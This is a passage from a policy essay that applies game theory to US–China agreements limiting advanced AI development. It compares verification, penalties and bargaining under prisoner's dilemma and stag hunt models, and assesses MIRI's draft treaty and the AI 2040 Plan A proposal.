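| Precise definition of a breach | Closes loopholes that a cheat could use | Keeps honest mistakes from looking like cheating |
| Register of AI chips, with inspections | Makes secret racing likely to fail | Shows each side that the other is still holding back |
| Penalties | Remove the gain from cheating | Matter little between willing parties |
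| Advance notice of large training runs, and a hotline | Help little, since a cheat can lie | Keep a misunderstanding from starting a race |

The agreement also needs common test methods, a format for reporting accidents and a figure for the limit. Agreeing on these raises problems of coordination and bargaining in either game.

### Why both games call for verification

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), a state that cheats in secret gains 1. Suppose the other side has a probability c of detecting the breach and can then impose a loss of L. Cheating is worth 4 − cL on average, so complying is at least as good only if cL is at least 1. The loss has to be at least 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least 5 if it is 20%. Better detection can make up for weaker penalties, but neither works without the other. Detection also has to be fast, because a penalty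 may not hurt a state that has already built a decisive system.

In a stag hunt, verification works by changing what each side believes. Suppose a government must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, as in the RAND example with a danger of 30, but is only 60% sure. Inspectors never accuse a compliant state, but they miss a cheat half the time. If they find nothing, the government can be 75% sure that its rival is complying. After a second clean inspection it can be 86% sure, and it does better by holding back even if the treaty contains no penalties. This assumes that the inspections are independent, but a site hidden well enough to escape one inspection would probably escape the next.

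*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin report on how states could check compliance with AI agreements, lists three purposes of verification: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting states show that they are complying. Deterrence matters most in a prisoner's dilemma and demonstrating compliance matters most in a stag hunt.

Inspections show what a state is doing now, but not what it intends to do next year. Parties to a stag hunt therefore also benefit from steps that a state planning to race would avoid. For example, each side could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its AI data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions this option but leaves it out of its draft treaty. Accepting such a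 switch would be strong evidence of good intentions, but a refusal would prove little because a state that merely feared its rival would refuse too.

Willing parties may also refuse ordinary inspections. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. This problem remains in a stag hunt, because a state that has no wish to cheat still has military secrets.

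### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If governments treat a prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, they may sign a pact that relies on declarations and goodwill, and the state that keeps it gets S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security, as Harack and colleagues note. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway.

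Mistaking a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma can prevent an agreement. In the stag hunt with R = 4 and P = 2, if inspections, lost secrets and delays reduce each side's payoff from an agreement by more than 2, both would rather race than sign, even though both would have accepted a less demanding agreement. Strict demands may also seem like accusations and start the spiral of suspicion that Jervis described. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they would not sign until they had worked out how to verify compliance.

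To compare these two risks, suppose a government has the stag hunt payoffs (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1) and strict verification would lower its payoff by 0.5. A strict pact is then worth 3.5 whether or not the rival wants to cheat. A light pact is worth 4 with a willing rival and 1 with one that exploits it, so it is better only if the chance of an exploitative rival is below one in six. If exploitation would be ruinous, with S = −5, the chance must be below one in 18. A government that thinks a rival's secret project could end its independence therefore has good reason to insist on strict terms, even if it believes the rival is probably sincere. The argument fails if the strict terms are so burdensome that the rival will not sign.

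Governments could also begin with a light agreement and tighten it. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and limited disclosures. The two countries then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems each year and warn each other before major training runs. They test verification methods and negotiate binding limits only after these steps. The early steps risk little and would help two willing governments learn to trust each other. But an exploitative government could also take them at little risk, so they would reveal less about its intentions. Both sides would also continue to build AI systems in the meantime.

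### Which parts need only a convention?

To compare training runs, the two countries need a common way to count operations, because a chip can do the same calculation at different levels of numerical precision. They also need a common unit for computing power. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 AI chip and express other chips as multiples of it. Choosing the unit is a dilemma of common aversions in Stein's sense. China might prefer a unit based on a Chinese chip, but once the two countries had settled on a unit, neither would gain much by secretly using a different one.

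Choosing a common format for AI accident reports, the earlier example, is the same kind of problem. But a common format does not reduce a developer's temptation to hide an embarrassing or illegal accident, so the duty to report honestly needs more protection than the format does.

Evaluation methods also divide this way. Both sides benefit from using the same procedures, because each can then interpret the other's results. But developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen, so Harack and colleagues advise states to keep some of their own tests secret.

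The figure for the limit also looks like a convention, if both countries prefer any limit within some range to an unrestricted race. They may disagree sharply about where in the range to set it, like the two drivers who each want to cross first. Unlike the drivers, they may also be tempted to exceed the limit after agreeing on it, so Fearon's sequence of bargaining followed by enforcement applies.

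### Who gains from the limit?

A freeze stops both countries where they are, so the leader keeps its advantage. A common ceiling at or above the leader's current level lets the laggard catch up. Suppose the leader is three steps ahead. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country and a race is worth 2. Each country also gains 1 for every step it is ahead or loses 1 for every step it is behind. The leader expects to keep its lead in a race, while the laggard expects to draw level.

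| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Race, as each side expects it to go | 5 | 2 |
| Freeze | 7 | 1 |
| Common ceiling that both reach | 4 | 4 |
| Limit that halves the lead | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The laggard rejects a freeze and the leader rejects a common ceiling, although both dislike racing. Both would accept any agreement that left the leader between one and two steps ahead, but an observer who saw only these two offers fail could easily conclude that the countries were in deadlock. If the laggard instead expected to stay three steps behind in a race, racing would be worth −1 to it and it would accept even a freeze.

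The negotiators could reach such a compromise through unequal ceilings, a later starting date for the leader or Stafford and Trager's proposed transfer of older discoveries. Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because states can bargain over which chips to cover, how much certainty to demand and where to put the monitoring equipment. More issues give them more ways to compensate each other.

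Unequal limits have a mixed record. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and allowed Japan only about three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A country that is behind may accept a lower limit for a while, then reject it as its power grows.

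### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its *Summary* (2026) of their draft treaty, the institute calls catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends how the United States and China should act, using a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table's details of Plan A come from a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

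| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Delay superintelligence by about ten years |
| Limit | No new training above 10²⁴ operations, and a ban on research that would get around the limit | Rapid growth in the early 2030s, then a pause at the level of human geniuses |
| Visibility | Both countries declare and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Auditors track 98.5% of AI chips |
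| Time to prepare | 120 days to register and gather the chips | One to two years to develop verification technology |

MIRI's draft has the precise definitions that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing at the site. The limit on unmonitored chips, 16 H100s, fits these thresholds. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Developers may keep using more powerful models that already exist, but may not retrain them extensively.

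Yet Scher and colleagues think the race is closer to a stag hunt. They call it "lose-lose" and describe the incentives to defect as illusory. Their treaty includes penalties because some governments might wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the treaty much harder to sign. Each country would have to ban some AI research, let foreign officials interview its scientists and accept foreign auditors in some organisations.

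The draft's enforcement is weaker than its definitions. If one country suspects a secret site in the other, it can request an inspection, and the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires a consensus of the governing council, whose original members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. That might be tolerable in a stag hunt, where a refusal would be a warning, but in a prisoner's dilemma a country that was cheating would refuse. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on a clause that allows it to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Deterrence would depend on whether it was willing to use these measures.

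Plan A also emphasises visibility, and aims for verification that does not depend on trust. Even so, a 1.5% gap in ten million chips is 150,000 chips, enough to fill a very large data centre. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what a hidden project could achieve before the other side noticed it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal, because the plan explains how to make computing power visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. Two governments that could see each other's chips perfectly would still have to decide when to pause, when to resume and what to do about an ambiguous result. MIRI's draft does assign those decisions to a council, though the council could easily deadlock.

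In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as a single actor. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. This division of power is as much a problem in a stag hunt as in a prisoner's dilemma, because China could believe that an American president wanted restraint and still doubt that the president could deliver it.

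The conflict over terms also affects both proposals. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone, which suggests that the lead was not large. The research group Forethought published an essay on Plan A. One reader praised the essay's "China-empowering critique" and asked how a deal could preserve the present balance of power. A Chinese negotiator would probably see preserving that balance as a reason not to sign.

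### Is a superintelligence project easy to recognise?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification of a narrow agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work. They draw on Vaynman and Volpe, who argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. General AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

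Very large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it.

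But finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Harack and colleagues, who include Katzke, note that the same hardware can train a new model or serve customers of an old one. Satellites can show the size of a building, and spies may learn what equipment is inside, but neither can reliably show whether every computation followed the rules. A developer could also split a training run across several sites. Harack and colleagues conclude that in 2025 states could not verify compliance with rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

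The method they propose would let a state prove what its chips had done without handing over its secrets:

1. Security features in the chips, or separate devices on the network, produce a short code that acts as a fingerprint of the data and software in each computation.
2. The state later submits the real data and software to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. The fingerprint shows whether these are the originals.
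4. Programs at the neutral centre check them against the rules and release only the result.

Some leading chips already have suitable security features. Engineers might develop the separate network devices within months, but new features inside chips would take years to spread. The method still depends on finding undeclared sites and preventing tampering with the equipment, and nobody has yet used it between two hostile states.

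Better algorithms could also make large data centres unnecessary, which Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote would make control harder. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, after five years about 400 chips could do the work of 100,000. This progress is the main reason for MIRI's ban on research, which is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Consumer hardware could become a problem too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A proposes tradable limits or redesigned consumer chips if production roughly doubles from its current level.

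Even with full access to a data centre, inspectors might be unable to tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary commercial one, because a company may pursue both with the same training run. MIRI's draft avoids the question of purpose by treating any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This gives inspectors something to measure, but it also prohibits harmless projects unless the treaty's technical body exempts them. Katzke and Futerman's claim is therefore more convincing about a project's size than about its aim.

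If each government needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will hold back, as with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, chip registers, satellite images and ordinary intelligence might be enough to begin with. If either is tempted to cheat, or needs to be 80% sure, the agreement would probably have to wait until the computations themselves can be monitored. In that case, governments that expect decisive AI systems within a few years would need to start building the monitoring equipment before they had agreed on a limit.
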